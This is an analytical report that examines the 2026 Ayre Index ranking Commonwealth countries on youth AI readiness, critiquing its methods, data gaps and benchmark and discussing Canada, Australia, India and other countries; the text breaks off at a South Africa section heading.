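# The Ayre Think Tank's 2026 ranking of Commonwealth countries on youth AI readiness

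## What the Ayre Index is, who made it and how it scores countries

The Ayre Index, whose full name is the 2026 Commonwealth Youth AI Readiness Index, ranks the 56 Commonwealth countries by how well placed their 15-to-29-year-olds are to benefit from artificial intelligence. The Ayre Think Tank, a private body, published it on 5 November 2026. It scores each country from 0 to 100. Singapore came first with 77.6, ahead of Malta with 75 and Australia with 71, according to allAfrica's *Maurice, premier pays africain du Commonwealth pour la préparation des jeunes* (2026), an article from the Mauritian newspaper L'Express. Britain and Canada came next. India came 11th, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Could Add $79 Billion To India's GDP In 10 Years* (2026).

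The think tank also set a benchmark readiness score of 53, which 15 countries reach and 41 do not. The 15 include three of the Commonwealth's 21 African members (Mauritius, South Africa and Nigeria), according to EconoTimes' *Ayre Index Estimates US$360 Billion Gap in Modeled Economic Gains* (2026).

No complete list of ranks turned up, because most outlets reported little beyond their own country's result, so the table below draws on several of them. South Africa's score comes from Mzekandaba's *Training partnerships spur SA's youth AI readiness* (2026), the Bahamas' from The Tribune's *Bahamas can boost economy by $348m in decade* (2026) and Rwanda's from RNA News' *Rwanda to gain US$237 million GDP boost if it capitalises on AI* (2026). Canada's rank comes from Ayre Think Tank's press release *Canada Ranks Fifth Among 56 Commonwealth Countries for Youth AI Readiness* (2026). Luka's *Malawi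 Ranks Last in Commonwealth Youth AI Readiness Index* and Camara's *Indice de préparation à l'IA* (2026) both put Malawi last. Where only a country's rank turned up, the table gives the range its score could fall in, based on the scores of countries ranked around it.

| Rank | Country | Readiness score | Source for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Singapore | 77.6 | allAfrica |
| 2 | Malta | 75 | allAfrica |
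| 3 | Australia | 71 | allAfrica |
| 4 | Britain | between 64.4 and 71 | EconoTimes |
| 5 | Canada | between 64.4 and 71 | Ayre Think Tank |
| 7 | Cyprus | between 64.4 and 71 | allAfrica |
| 8 | Mauritius | 64.4 | allAfrica |
| 9 | New Zealand | between 56.8 and 64.4 | allAfrica |
| 11 | India | between 56.8 and 64.4 | Free Press Journal |
| 13 | South Africa | 56.8 | Mzekandaba |
| 15 | Nigeria | between 53 and 56.8 | allAfrica |
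| 16 | Seychelles | between 44.7 and 53 | allAfrica |
| 17 | Ghana | between 44.7 and 53 | allAfrica |
| 22 | Kenya | between 44.7 and 53 | allAfrica |
| 30 | Bahamas | 44.7 | The Tribune |
| 47 | Rwanda | 38.1 | RNA News |
| 56 | Malawi | below 38.1 | Luka |

The ranks of Cyprus and New Zealand are inferred from L'Express, which put Mauritius, in eighth place, between them. According to the Tribune, Trinidad and Tobago, Fiji, Jamaica, Uganda and Antigua and Barbuda all finished above the Bahamas, and Barbados finished below it. Searches did not identify the countries in sixth, tenth, twelfth and fourteenth place, all of which met the benchmark.

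### The summit and the launch

The Ayre Think Tank launched its index at the 2026 Commonwealth Heads of Government Meeting in the Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda. Commonwealth presidents and prime ministers normally gather for this meeting every two years. The Commonwealth is a voluntary association of 56 countries, most of them former British territories. Its members range in population from India, with more than 1.4 billion people, to Tuvalu, with about ten thousand. The index is the think tank's own work, and its launch at the summit does not mean that the member governments endorsed it.

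The think tank issued its global press release, Ayre Think Tank's *AI boom risks widening divide between rich and poor nations* (2026), from the Antiguan capital, St John's, at 06:00 GMT on 5 November. It led with a US$360 billion "divide" in projected economic gains. The Canadian version followed an hour later. Other countries also got their own versions, and some outlets published them nearly unchanged. The RNA News article on Rwanda credits "CHOGM 2026", the summit's initials, as its source. Its two supporting quotations also appear, lightly trimmed, in Mzekandaba's article for the South African technology site ITWeb. The number of articles about the index therefore greatly overstates how many outlets examined it independently.

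The Tribune, a Bahamian newspaper, covered the index in more depth than most outlets. Its business editor, Neil Hartnell, quoted both the press statement and the white paper (the think tank's name for the full report), asked the responsible minister for a response and interviewed a local IT consultant. Much of the following description of the method relies on that one article.

### Who is behind it

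Calvin Ayre, whom the press release for Rwanda calls an "Antiguan-Canadian philanthropist", founded the think tank. He made his name in online gambling. He launched the gambling company Bodog in 2000, according to Ayre Group, the private investment firm he also founded. The firm now invests in and develops real estate, including hotels and farmland, and the Calvin Ayre Foundation is its charitable arm.

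Ayre is also a major figure in Antigua and Barbuda, which hosted the summit. Antigua.news' *Calvin Ayre, the single largest private sector developer in Antigua and Barbuda* (2023) reports that he was born in Canada and became an Antiguan citizen under the ordinary immigration law, not through the country's programme for investors. The title repeats a claim by the prime minister, Gaston Browne, who said that Ayre was "easily" the largest. Antigua.news' *Calvin Ayre Explains Choice of Nikki Beach Hospitality for New Tourism Project* (2024) reports that Ayre attended the groundbreaking for a US$400 million beach resort in October 2024. Local media call him "Ambassador". The day after the launch, he congratulated Browne on the summit, according to ABS TV Radio's *Ambassador Calvin Ayre Commends Antigua and Barbuda on Successful Hosting of CHOGM* (2026).

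This account of his career comes from his own company and from news outlets in a country where he is a leading investor. It is reasonable evidence of what he owns and builds, but a poor guide to how an outsider would judge his record. I found no profile of him by a major independent outlet.

These connections would matter less if the people who did the scoring were named. The press text refers only to "researchers", and a search found no named authors, partner institution or statement of who paid for the work. Nothing suggests that Ayre or the Antiguan government influenced any country's score, but outsiders have no way to check.

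The link to the index in Mzekandaba's article leads to a shared online folder belonging to a firm called Zebek. Zebek's directory of clients contains a folder for the Ayre Think Tank, which holds a "White Paper 1" folder with a subfolder for distribution to the media. So the think tank was a client of Zebek, and the firm stored the copy meant for the press. It is unclear from the path whether Zebek contributed to the research. The numbering suggests that the think tank may plan more white papers.

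The press release quotes only one academic, Professor C. Justin Robinson, Pro Vice-Chancellor of the University of the West Indies and principal of its Five Islands Campus in Antigua. Robinson said that young people should be able to do more than "consume AI products made elsewhere", that the index gives a clearer view of where choices are most urgent, and that "we should use it". I found no evidence that he helped design the index, supplied data for it or reviewed it.

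Robinson's remarks are a supporter's comment, though, and should not count as outside review. Ayre's foundation had put roughly $540,000 into a scheme to help 200 students in financial difficulty at the Five Islands Campus, according to *Ambassador Calvin Ayre launch $540,000 project to benefit UWI Five Islands* (Antigua.news, 2023). The gift does not make his comment insincere, and he made much the same case in June 2025, when he hosted the campus's second annual AI conference and told delegates that no "algorithm from Silicon Valley" could fully comprehend the region's challenges (The UWI, 2025).

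### How a composite index works

The Ayre Index is a composite index, a single number made by putting many measures, called indicators, on a common scale and combining them. The best-known composite index is probably the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income.

Indicators come in different units. Nobody can sensibly add the percentage of people with 4G coverage to the price of mobile data. The builder of the index therefore rescales each one first, usually by choosing a floor and a ceiling and working out how far between them a country lies:

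rescaled value = 100 × (country's value − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

For an indicator on which lower is better, such as price, the builder subtracts the rescaled value from 100. The builder then chooses weights, which add up to one and determine how much each indicator counts. Finally, the builder multiplies each rescaled value by its weight and adds up the results.

Here are two invented countries and three invented indicators.

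| Indicator | Floor and ceiling | Country A | A rescaled | Country B | B rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population with 4G coverage | 40% and 100% | 97% | 95 | 70% | 50 |
| Young people who can use a spreadsheet | 0% and 50% | 10% | 20 | 35% | 70 |
| Price of mobile data as a share of income (lower is better) | 0% and 10% | 2% | 80 | 4% | 60 |

With equal weights, Country A scores (95 + 20 + 80) ÷ 3 = 65 and Country B scores (50 + 70 + 60) ÷ 3 = 60, so A ranks higher.

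Now suppose the builder decides that skills matter more than networks, and gives the spreadsheet indicator half the weight and the other two a quarter each. Country A drops to 23.75 + 10 + 20 = 53.75 and Country B rises to 12.5 + 35 + 15 = 62.5, so the order reverses even though nothing has changed in either country. If the other two indicators share the remaining weight equally, the order reverses once the spreadsheet indicator carries more than about 39% of the total, which is not far above its original third.

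People usually argue about the weights, but the choice of floor and ceiling can also change the ranking. If the weights are equal again and the floor for 4G coverage is 0% instead of 40%, A's rescaled value becomes 97 and B's becomes 70, so the gap between them on that indicator shrinks from 45 points to 27. The totals are then 65.7 for A and 66.7 for B, which puts B ahead again.

Missing data can also change a country's score. Suppose nobody has surveyed spreadsheet skills in Country A. If the builder averages the two remaining indicators, A's score rises from 65 to 87.5, because the missing figure was its worst. If the builder counts the blank as zero, A gets 58.3, almost 30 points less than under the first rule. Some builders deduct points for gaps. According to AlexaBlockchain, the company iSharing did so in a separate youth AI ranking in 2026, which combined six indicators, including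 internet use and the supply of science and engineering graduates, into a score from 0 to 100.

Composite indexes can still be useful. A country that leads on nearly every indicator will lead under almost any weights. But readers can learn little from a rank in the middle of a table until the index's builder discloses the weights, the scales and how missing data is handled.

### What the Ayre Index measures

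The index draws on 1,128 sources and 102 indicators, according to allAfrica, but in The Tribune the think tank refers to "the study's 111 measures". No explanation for the difference was found.

Groups of indicators form components, each with its own score out of 10. The Tribune's quotations contain the names of five:

- meaningful access
- education and training provision
- digital, data, media and AI capability
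- purposeful use and creation
- motivation and confidence

The white paper also makes recommendations on routes from training into work, AI tools in local languages and safeguards that let young people question automated decisions, and the index may have a component for any of these.

The Bahamas is the most useful test case because it has the widest gaps in its data. It scores 8.2 out of 10 for meaningful access. Everyone has electricity, 4G covers 95% of the population, and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, estimates that 92.5% of people use the internet. It scores 2 for education and training, based on only three measures, one of which covers general teacher training, not training to teach AI. It has no score for the other three components.

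The think tank deserves some credit for publishing a measure of this problem. Its data-gap score runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more missing evidence. The Bahamas has the highest score in the Commonwealth, at 78.5, and even Mauritius, which ranks eighth overall, scores 49.4.

The data-gap scores also show that some measures carry more weight than others. The Bahamas lacks 78 of the 111 measures, or 70%. Dominica and Saint Kitts and Nevis each lack 79, yet their data-gap scores are lower, which could not happen if every measure counted equally. The white paper attributes the Bahamas' higher score to "where its missing evidence falls within the framework". A common way to produce this effect is to give each component the same share of the total, however many measures it contains. A measure in a component of five would then count twice as much as one in a component of ten. It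 is unclear whether the think tank did this, or whether it used the same weights for the readiness score. The weights themselves were not found.

How the index treats blanks is just as unclear. The Bahamas has an overall score of 44.7 despite having no result on three of the five named components. A plain average of its two results would give 51, and counting the three blanks as zero, with equal weights for all five components, would give about 20. Neither matches, so the index doesn't use either rule in its simplest form. Ignoring the blanks and weighting access at 40% and education at 60% would give 44.8, but plenty of other formulas would come as close, especially if the index has further components. Whatever the formula, the Bahamas' 30th place rests on 33 measures out of 111, so its position relative to a country a few places away means little.

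The think tank refers to "qualifying" information and scores, which implies a minimum standard for evidence, but no description of that standard was found. The standard allowed some evidence about other age groups. For Rwanda, the findings on practical AI use came from conversations between one AI assistant and users of all ages, according to the release in RNA News. The release does not make clear how much those conversations contributed to Rwanda's score of 38.1.

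The answers to most of these questions may well be in the white paper. EconoTimes also mentions a public report page where the think tank describes some of its results, but a search did not find that page.

### Why 53?

The coverage relies heavily on the benchmark, which divides the Commonwealth into 15 countries that are ready and 41 that are not. The US$360 billion figure is the difference between the projected gains of those two groups. I found no explanation for why the benchmark was set at 53.

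The benchmark is neither the median nor the average score. Only 15 of the 56 countries reach it, whereas half would exceed the median. Even if every country, including those missing from the table, had the highest score its rank allows, the average would be only about 51.5, which is below the benchmark.

Several countries score close to the benchmark, so its exact level affects which ones pass. South Africa scores 56.8, and the 14th-placed country and Nigeria score between 53 and 56.8. If the benchmark were 57, all three would have failed, and Mauritius would have been the only African country to pass.

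## Canada and the other leading countries

Canada finished fifth and is the best documented of the top five because Ayre Think Tank issued a separate press release about it. Its exact readiness score was not found, but it lies between 64.4 and 71.

The think tank attributes Canada's position to "strong connectivity and digital capabilities" and says its weaknesses are in education and practical AI use. The strengths presumably correspond to the index's components for meaningful access and digital capability, and the weaknesses to education and training provision and to purposeful use.

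No component scores for Canada turned up either, so it is unclear what the think tank means by "gaps in practical AI use". The phrase could mean that young Canadians scored poorly, which is the more natural reading, or that evidence is missing, as it is for the Bahamas. The Canadian evidence may also cover people outside the 15-to-29 age group, as Rwanda's did.

### Research strength and everyday use

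In the press article *Canada ranks fifth for youth AI readiness*, Sandle (2026) describes Canada as a country that helped pioneer AI but struggles to turn that strength into practical adoption and opportunities for young people.

Canada is strong in AI research. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta shared the 2024 award for work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. But the biggest AI companies were built outside Canada, as Forster (2026) points out in *Canada's place at the AI frontier*.

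The evidence on the other half of the claim is mostly about training and mostly covers Canadians of all ages. KPMG and the University of Melbourne ranked Canada 44th out of 47 countries for AI training and literacy, according to Arts Incubator's *Low rankings in global trust and training studies*. Only 24% of Canadians said they had received any training. *Only 37% of Canadians feel adequately trained on AI* (Kervin, 2026) gives a higher figure, but feeling adequately trained is not the same as having taken a course.

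The KPMG ranking looks odd. Polytechnics Canada's *How Canada can succeed in the global AI race* reports that Canada placed 28th out of 30 advanced economies in a KPMG study, probably the same one. If so, 27 advanced economies and 16 of the 17 developing countries surveyed outscored Canada on AI training and literacy. Those developing countries may train more people, but people in countries where AI is more popular may also rate their own knowledge more generously, and online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach the educated and well connected. I would not put much weight on Canada's exact position.

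The evidence about young Canadians is thinner. For *Ready for AI* (2025), by Actua, a Canadian charity that teaches science and technology to young people, the polling firm Abacus Data surveyed 1,000 young people and their parents or caregivers, along with more than 500 educators. According to CanadianSME's *AI Skills Gap*, the survey found that 84% of the young people said they had more to learn about AI, and that many educators felt unprepared to teach it. The finding about educators is more useful than the 84% figure, which means little because plenty of experts would also say they have more to learn. The involvement of parents also suggests that many respondents were of school age, so the survey may overlap with only the youngest part of the index's age range.

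Colleges and universities cover more of that range. Signal49 Research's *Preparing an AI-Ready Workforce* (2026) found that a few institutions run AI literacy training across the whole campus, but most are struggling with where to begin because of limited resources and inconsistent guidance. One person quoted in the report said, "I don't think we can get students ready for AI just yet."

The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) released that study. *Closing the AI literacy divide* (2026) describes a "critical disconnect" between Canada's research and the readiness of its workforce, which is close to the think tank's argument. Amii runs a training programme with $5 million from Google's charitable arm, so it has an interest in people taking the problem seriously.

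These figures support the claim that Canada is much better at AI research than at teaching people to use AI. They do not establish a gap in everyday use, because none of them measures how often Canadians aged 15 to 29 use AI. To show that gap, the think tank would need this number for both Canada and countries with weaker research.

Young people in England seem to use AI widely without being taught much about it. The think tank Public First polled 4,000 young people there and found that 87% had used an AI tool, according to Greensheets' *Benefits of AI will be 'squandered' without urgent action, report warns* (2026). The same report argues that English schools are still preparing pupils for a world without AI. Young Canadians can download the same apps, and their access does not depend on Canada's strength in AI research.

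The Canadian government is trying to improve AI teaching. *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy* (Friesen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the government launched a $13 million National AI Literacy Initiative, with free courses for up to one million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 school educators. If the courses reached all of them, the budget would come to about $12 a person, which might pay for a decent online course but not for much contact with a teacher. The initiative began only two months before the think tank published the index, so it can hardly have affected Canada's result.

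### Singapore, Malta and Britain

No component scores were found for the four countries above Canada, so their ranks have to be explained from other evidence. They may rank higher partly because they are better documented. allAfrica's article describes Mauritius's data-gap score as one of the largest in the leading group, which suggests that most of the others have less missing data.

Singapore's first place is the least surprising result in the index. The country also led the 2023 global Youth Development Index, in which the Commonwealth Secretariat compares young people's health, education, employment and other conditions. *Singapore, Germany, Finland lead youth AI readiness ranks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Singapore also came first in iSharing's youth AI ranking of more than 120 countries, ahead of Germany and Finland. TechRound also reports that Singapore ranks first for youth AI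 preparedness, that 36.3% of its recent graduates studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and that 94% of its population uses the internet.

These rankings are not fully independent of one another. For example, both iSharing and the Ayre Think Tank count internet access, which raises the score of any country where nearly everyone is online. Evidence on what people do with AI is more informative. Singapore also led when the research outlet Cybernews used app store data to compare consumer adoption of AI apps, followed by Chile and the United Arab Emirates, according to Combs (2026), in *Singapore, Chile and UAE lead in AI adoption, study finds*. That comparison covers consumers in general, not just the young.

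Singapore also teaches AI in schools. Since 2025 its education ministry and its media and technology regulator have offered "AI for Fun", an optional course of five to ten hours for primary and secondary pupils. Most of those pupils are under 15, so the course will affect future editions of the index more than this one. No figures were found for how many pupils have taken it.

Malta's programme is newer and open to adults. More than 29,000 people registered for and started the government's AI għal Kulħadd ("AI for All") in its first seven weeks, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). Malta has fewer than 600,000 residents, so that is about one in twenty, which is fast for a public training scheme. But the figure does not show how many finished or how many were young. The newspaper published it in July 2026, so the programme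 probably came too late to explain Malta's second place. Malta more likely ranks high because it is rich, and because its small size and dense population make it cheap to connect.

Britain is harder to explain. The Public First poll suggests that many young people use AI, but it covers only England and includes children below the index's age range. Use peaked at 90% among 13-to-14-year-olds. The poll also found that 38% of young people agreed they were better at using AI than their teachers. If the think tank found something similar, Britain would resemble Canada in having good access but weak teaching.

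### Australia in two rankings

Australia came third in the Ayre Index but 16th in the 2026 World Digital and AI Ranking, which the Swiss business school IMD published the same month. IMD judges how well economies adopt, deploy and govern digital technology and AI, using 88 criteria. The table below gives some of the details from Dynamic Business' *Australia climbed the rankings on digital skills and investment*.

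| IMD measure | Australia's rank in 2025 | Australia's rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 19 | 16 |
| Governance | 10 | 6 |
| Technology and infrastructure | 22 | 15 |
| Workforce development | 15 | 10 |
| Talent | 18 | 4 |
| Capital and AI investment | 42 | 27 |
| Efficiency | 29 | 29 |

Much of the difference between Australia's third place in the Ayre Index and its 16th place in IMD's ranking arises because IMD also ranks the United States, China, Switzerland and other rich economies outside the Commonwealth. If only two of the 15 economies above Australia in IMD's list were Commonwealth members, Australia would be third among the members there as well. A fair comparison would rank only the Commonwealth countries that appear in both lists.

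The criteria also differ, as IMD's ranking covers whole economies, including companies and governments, whereas the Ayre Index covers only young people. Australia's worst results in IMD's ranking are largely about business. It came 50th for the agility of companies, 46th for the use of big data and analytics and 40th for employee training. Young Australians could be very well prepared for AI even if the country's companies are not.

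Skills are the one area where the rankings may really conflict. IMD ranks Australia 49th for digital and technological skills, which is hard to reconcile with its third place for youth readiness. Young Australians might be much more skilled than older ones. But IMD has traditionally based this measure on a survey of executives, who may be comparing their staff with the staff they want rather than with staff in other countries. Australia's score for digital capability in the Ayre Index would help show whether the two rankings conflict.

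Single-year ranks also deserve some caution. Australia rose 14 places for talent in one year, but a country's stock of talent does not change that quickly.

### Do the top places go to the richest countries?

Ayre Think Tank presented its results as a warning about the gap between rich and poor nations. But its benchmark ranks countries by readiness, not income, as EconoTimes noted. The table below compares readiness and income for the 17 countries whose ranks are known. The GDP figures are approximate 2024 values at market exchange rates.

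| Rank in the Ayre Index | Country | GDP per head (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Singapore | 91,000 |
| 2 | Malta | 42,000 |
| 3 | Australia | 64,000 |
| 4 | Britain | 53,000 |
| 5 | Canada | 54,000 |
| 7 | Cyprus | 39,000 |
| 8 | Mauritius | 12,000 |
| 9 | New Zealand | 49,000 |
| 11 | India | 2,700 |
| 13 | South Africa | 6,300 |
| 15 | Nigeria | 1,100 |
| 16 | Seychelles | 18,000 |
| 17 | Ghana | 2,400 |
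| 22 | Kenya | 2,200 |
| 30 | Bahamas | 39,000 |
| 47 | Rwanda | 1,000 |
| 56 | Malawi | 500 |

The two orders are similar. Their rank correlation is about 0.8, or about 0.9 without the Bahamas, on a scale where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. But these 17 countries are not a random sample, and they include only six of the 41 that missed the benchmark, so the correlation for the whole Commonwealth could be quite different.

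Income is a less reliable guide to which countries met the benchmark. Eight of the ten countries with more than $10,000 a head met it, but so did India, South Africa and Nigeria, three of the seven poorer ones. Seychelles and the Bahamas, which are much richer than those three, did not. It is therefore misleading to describe the two groups as "rich and poor nations".

Income also explains little within the top five. Malta is the poorest of them on these figures but came second, although lower prices there make the gap in living standards smaller than the gap in income. This is likely because some indicators, such as access to electricity and 4G coverage, cannot exceed 100%, and rich countries are already close to that limit. Differences between them must then come from things like teaching and use, where extra wealth does not guarantee a better result. Mauritius supports this explanation,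 since it has less than a fifth of Australia's GDP per head but scored only 6.6 points lower.

The Bahamas is the big exception. It is about as rich as Cyprus but finished 23 places lower, and it also ranked below Uganda, where GDP per head is about $1,000. Young Bahamians may well be less prepared than their country's wealth would suggest, but missing surveys may explain the low rank as much as any lack of skills.

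## India: eleventh place and more than half of the Commonwealth's young people

India came 11th in the Ayre Index with a readiness score between 56.8 and 64.4, so it cleared the benchmark by at least 3.8 points. Of the countries known to have met it, only Nigeria is poorer.

The think tank credits India with extensive digital infrastructure, widespread 4G and affordable mobile data, according to *AI could add $79 billion to India's economy in a decade* (2026), a story by the Indian news agency IANS. It lists phone ownership and jobs as weaknesses. It also puts the number of Indians aged 15 to 29 at about 382 million, more than the population of the United States.

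### The survey behind the enthusiasm

Nearly 89% of young Indians expected to use AI for education or work within a year, IANS reports, and more than 60% were confident about managing their interactions with AI tools. None of the coverage names the survey behind these figures, but the most likely source is a poll that the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) commissioned in 21 countries.

The main evidence is the wording of the questions. UNDP's *AI & Human Development Survey 2025* (2025), the questionnaire for that poll, includes a question on how likely people were to use an AI tool over the next 12 months for purposes including "work tasks" and "education and training", and another on whether they agreed that they were confident in their ability to control their interactions with AI systems.

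The list of countries is also consistent with the 89% coming from UNDP's poll. The think tank gives similar figures on expected use for South Africa (88.2%) and Nigeria (about nine in ten), and UNDP polled both. UNDP did not poll Rwanda, and RNA News reports that the think tank lacked enough evidence to assess young people's confidence there. UNDP's *Explore and download survey data* (2025) offers the full data file, so anyone with statistical software could settle the question by recalculating the 89%.

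If the match is right, the Indian sample was small. The polling company GeoPoll interviewed 1,030 people of all ages there by telephone between November 2024 and January 2025, according to UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025). Across the 21 countries, 6% of respondents were aged 15 to 17 and 35% were aged 18 to 35. If India's sample had a similar mix, it contained roughly 300 people aged 15 to 29, and the margin of error would be about four percentage points on the 89% and about six on the 60%.

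GeoPoll used web surveys only in Germany and the United States, so its Indian poll avoided online recruitment, which often leads technology polls to overstate enthusiasm. But a telephone poll still misses people who cannot be reached by phone, and the think tank found that about a third of young Indians do not own one. If the poll reached only phone owners, and nobody else expected to use AI, the true share expecting to use it would be 59%, not 89%. The share is surely higher than 59%, because people answer shared phones and borrow them to go online, but the poll probably over-represents the better connected. GeoPoll set quotas for age, gender and education, which would correct a shortage of women, for example, but not a shortage of women without phones.

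The questions were also fairly easy to say yes to. Respondents could choose "somewhat likely" as well as "very likely", and the think tank seems to have counted anyone who expected to use AI for either work or education. The confidence question is about control rather than skill, so someone who never opens a chatbot could reasonably say they control their interactions with it.

Tech Brew (2025) reports that only 14.4% of people in countries with low or medium human development, a group that includes India, had used AI for health, education or work in the previous month, while around two-thirds expected to do so within a year. The two figures are not quite comparable, since a year gives people more chances to use AI than a month, and both cover all ages rather than just young people.

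The 12 months had ended most of a year before the index appeared, though, so the 89% was an old forecast. Evidence of how young Indians use AI now would be more useful. Head Held High Foundation's *Insights into Bharats AI Generation* (2026) is the first study in a planned annual index of young people in India's villages and small towns. If later editions also cover AI, they could show how its use changes outside the big cities.

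The UNDP poll may also have affected the ranking. It covered only seven of the 56 Commonwealth countries: Australia, Bangladesh, Fiji, India, Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa. India, Nigeria and South Africa are also the three poorer countries known to have met the benchmark by a route other than wealth. Strong results for motivation and confidence may have helped them, since many countries had no comparable survey. Testing this would require the index's weights and its rule for missing data.

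### Widespread networks, shared phones

India's networks are as extensive as the think tank says. The country had more than 1.02 billion internet connections in 2026, up from about 250 million in 2014, and 5G reached almost every district, according to an official fact sheet reported in *India Emerges as Global Digital Powerhouse in 12 Years* (IANS, 2026). The mobile industry counts about 1.2 billion active mobile connections, according to Prokerala's *India must build AI‑ready networks, speed enterprise digitisation* (2026). These totals are a poor measure of how many people are connected, because one person can have two SIM cards and another none.

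Surveys of people are more useful. India's statistics ministry, MoSPI, surveyed 142,065 people in 34,950 households from January to March 2025, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Comprehensive Modular Survey*. The findings on use appear in MoSPI's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025) and The Week's *Almost all persons are able to do UPI transaction in India* (2025). The ownership figures come from PWOnlyIAS's *Comprehensive Modular Survey*, a summary on an exam-coaching site.

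| Measure | Age group | Countryside | Towns and cities | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a mobile phone in the past three months | 15 to 29 | 96.8% | 97.6% | MoSPI |
| Used the internet in the past three months | 15 to 29 | 92.7% | 95.7% | The Week |
| Men who own a mobile phone | 15 and over | 80.7% | 90% | PWOnlyIAS |
| Women who own a mobile phone | 15 and over | 48% | 72% | PWOnlyIAS |

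The figures for men and women come from a coaching site, which is a weak source, but they average about 70%. This agrees with the overall ownership rate in *Why India needs to urgently address gender gap in digital skills* (Tewari, 2025). The News Minute also ran that article.

Nearly every young Indian uses a phone, but only about two-thirds have their own. Phone sharing is the main reason for the gap. MoSPI counted anyone who had made a personal call or gone online at least once in three months as a user, so a single call on someone else's phone would qualify. The think tank's two-thirds is close to the official ownership rate of 70% for everyone aged 15 and over, but the coverage does not give a source for the think tank's figure, and no official rate for ages 15 to 29 was found.

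Phone ownership is the better measure for AI, because a young woman who borrows the family phone for half an hour in the evening can ask a chatbot a question but will struggle to finish an online course, keep her conversations private or do paid work through an app. The type of phone is a smaller obstacle, since MoSPI found that 95.5% of rural and 97.6% of urban young phone owners have a smartphone. Combining those shares with the think tank's ownership figure of two-thirds suggests that about 64% of young Indians own a smartphone.

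A third of India's 382 million young people, about 127 million, do not own any phone. That is roughly eight times the number of young South Africans.

Cheaper data would not necessarily help them. The economist Rohini Pande, quoted by The News Minute, called the situation "even more of a puzzle" because owning and using a phone costs much less in India than in sub-Saharan Africa. If price were the main barrier, it would presumably affect Indian men and women more equally. Families' views about whether a daughter or wife should have her own phone probably matter more, and an index that scores countries on low prices and wide coverage will not measure those views.

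The choice of indicator could therefore make a large difference to India's score, because young Indians look much like people in a rich country in their internet use but not in their phone ownership.

### Work and training

According to IANS, the think tank also found that about 30% of young Indians were not in employment, education or training, and that nearly 86% of young workers were in the informal sector. The first figure would mean about 115 million people. This group consists largely of women doing unpaid work at home, so it probably overlaps heavily with the group that has no phone.

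Both figures remain unconfirmed. They can be checked against MoSPI's Periodic Labour Force Survey, the official source on employment, but news reports often confuse the "informal sector" with "informal employment". The informal sector normally means small, unregistered businesses. Informal employment is a larger category because it also includes people who work for registered companies without a proper contract or benefits.

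If the 86% figure is roughly right, it limits what AI training can achieve. Office workers can use a chatbot to draft reports and analyse spreadsheets, and their employers may pay for training. Today's AI tools can do fewer of the tasks of a street vendor or a casual building worker, who usually has no employer who would pay.

Ayre told IANS that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had announced plans in August 2026 to train ten million young people in AI skills within a year, and that new programmes with the chipmaker Intel's Indian arm followed in September. Ten million is only about one in 38 young Indians, while Malta's programme signed up about one in twenty of all the country's residents in seven weeks. India's plan came too late to have had much effect on its 2026 score.

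### Counting countries and counting people

The Commonwealth has about 732 million people aged 15 to 29, and 382 million of them (52%) live in India. Because India met the benchmark, most of the Commonwealth's young people live in a country that did, even though 41 of the 56 countries missed it.

India alone has more than half of the Commonwealth's young people, and the other successful countries widen the majority. South Africa adds about 16 million (Gibson, 2026, *SA and Mauritius lead Africa in AI Youth Readiness Index*), bringing the total to 398 million, or 54%. Nigeria adds roughly 60 million, and Britain, Canada and Australia together add about 26 million, bringing the share to about two-thirds.

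| Way of counting | Met the benchmark | Missed the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 27% | 73% |
| Young people (approximate) | 66% | 34% |

Four countries met the benchmark, but their names were not found, so the table puts them in the second column of the population count. The true share that met the benchmark is therefore slightly higher than the table shows, or much higher if one of the four is Pakistan or Bangladesh.

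Counting countries makes sense for questions about governments, because each one sets its own school curriculum and telecoms policy and has a seat at the summit where the think tank launched the index. If 41 governments have serious work to do, that is worth knowing. But the count is a poor guide to how many people are affected, since it gives Tuvalu the same weight as India.

Counting people is better for questions about scale, such as how many young people might need training or devices, but it makes the result depend almost entirely on India. If India had scored just below 53 and the other 55 countries' scores had stayed the same, the share of young people in successful countries would have fallen from about two-thirds to about one in seven.

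Neither count measures how many young people are themselves ready for AI. India met the benchmark, but 127 million young Indians don't have their own phone, about half the number of young people in all the countries that missed the benchmark. A donor who used the benchmark to decide where to send money would overlook these young Indians.

### Differences within India

A single score is a rough summary of any country, and especially of India, where some states are the size of large nations. Madhya Pradesh has more people than Britain, and only 42.4% of women there own a mobile phone, according to PWOnlyIAS. The national average is 56.2%, but the figure is 39% in neighbouring Chhattisgarh and 85% in Kerala, a gap of 46 points. Goa and Ladakh reach 92%, but Kerala is the fairer comparison because it has about 35 million people and they are tiny.

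Phone ownership also differs more between men and women than between town and countryside. Women in towns are less likely to own a phone than men in villages. Among young people, the gap in internet use between town and countryside is only three points.

These ownership figures cover everyone aged 15 and over, and older women probably lower the figure for women. Ownership among young women may be much closer to that among young men. Among 15-to-24-year-olds, 97.8% of men and 96.1% of women had recently used a mobile phone, according to People's Archive of Rural India. But usage figures don't distinguish people who own a phone from those who share one, and Tewari argues that the divide now shows up in digital skills, which fewer women have.

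The think tank could report some of this variation using existing data. MoSPI's survey is large enough to support separate figures for most states and for men and women. The UNDP poll is too small for this, since its 300 or so young Indians would average about eight in each of the country's 36 states and territories.

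## South Africa, Mauritius and Nigeria: the three African countries that met the benchmark

Of the Commonwealth's 21 African members, only South Africa, Mauritius and Nigeria reached the benchmark of 53, and there are reasons to be cautious about each result. Young South Africans use AI, but many have no job. Mauritius has no data for 40% of its indicators. Nigeria scored less than one out of ten for digital capability.

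### South Africa: plenty of AI use and too few jobs

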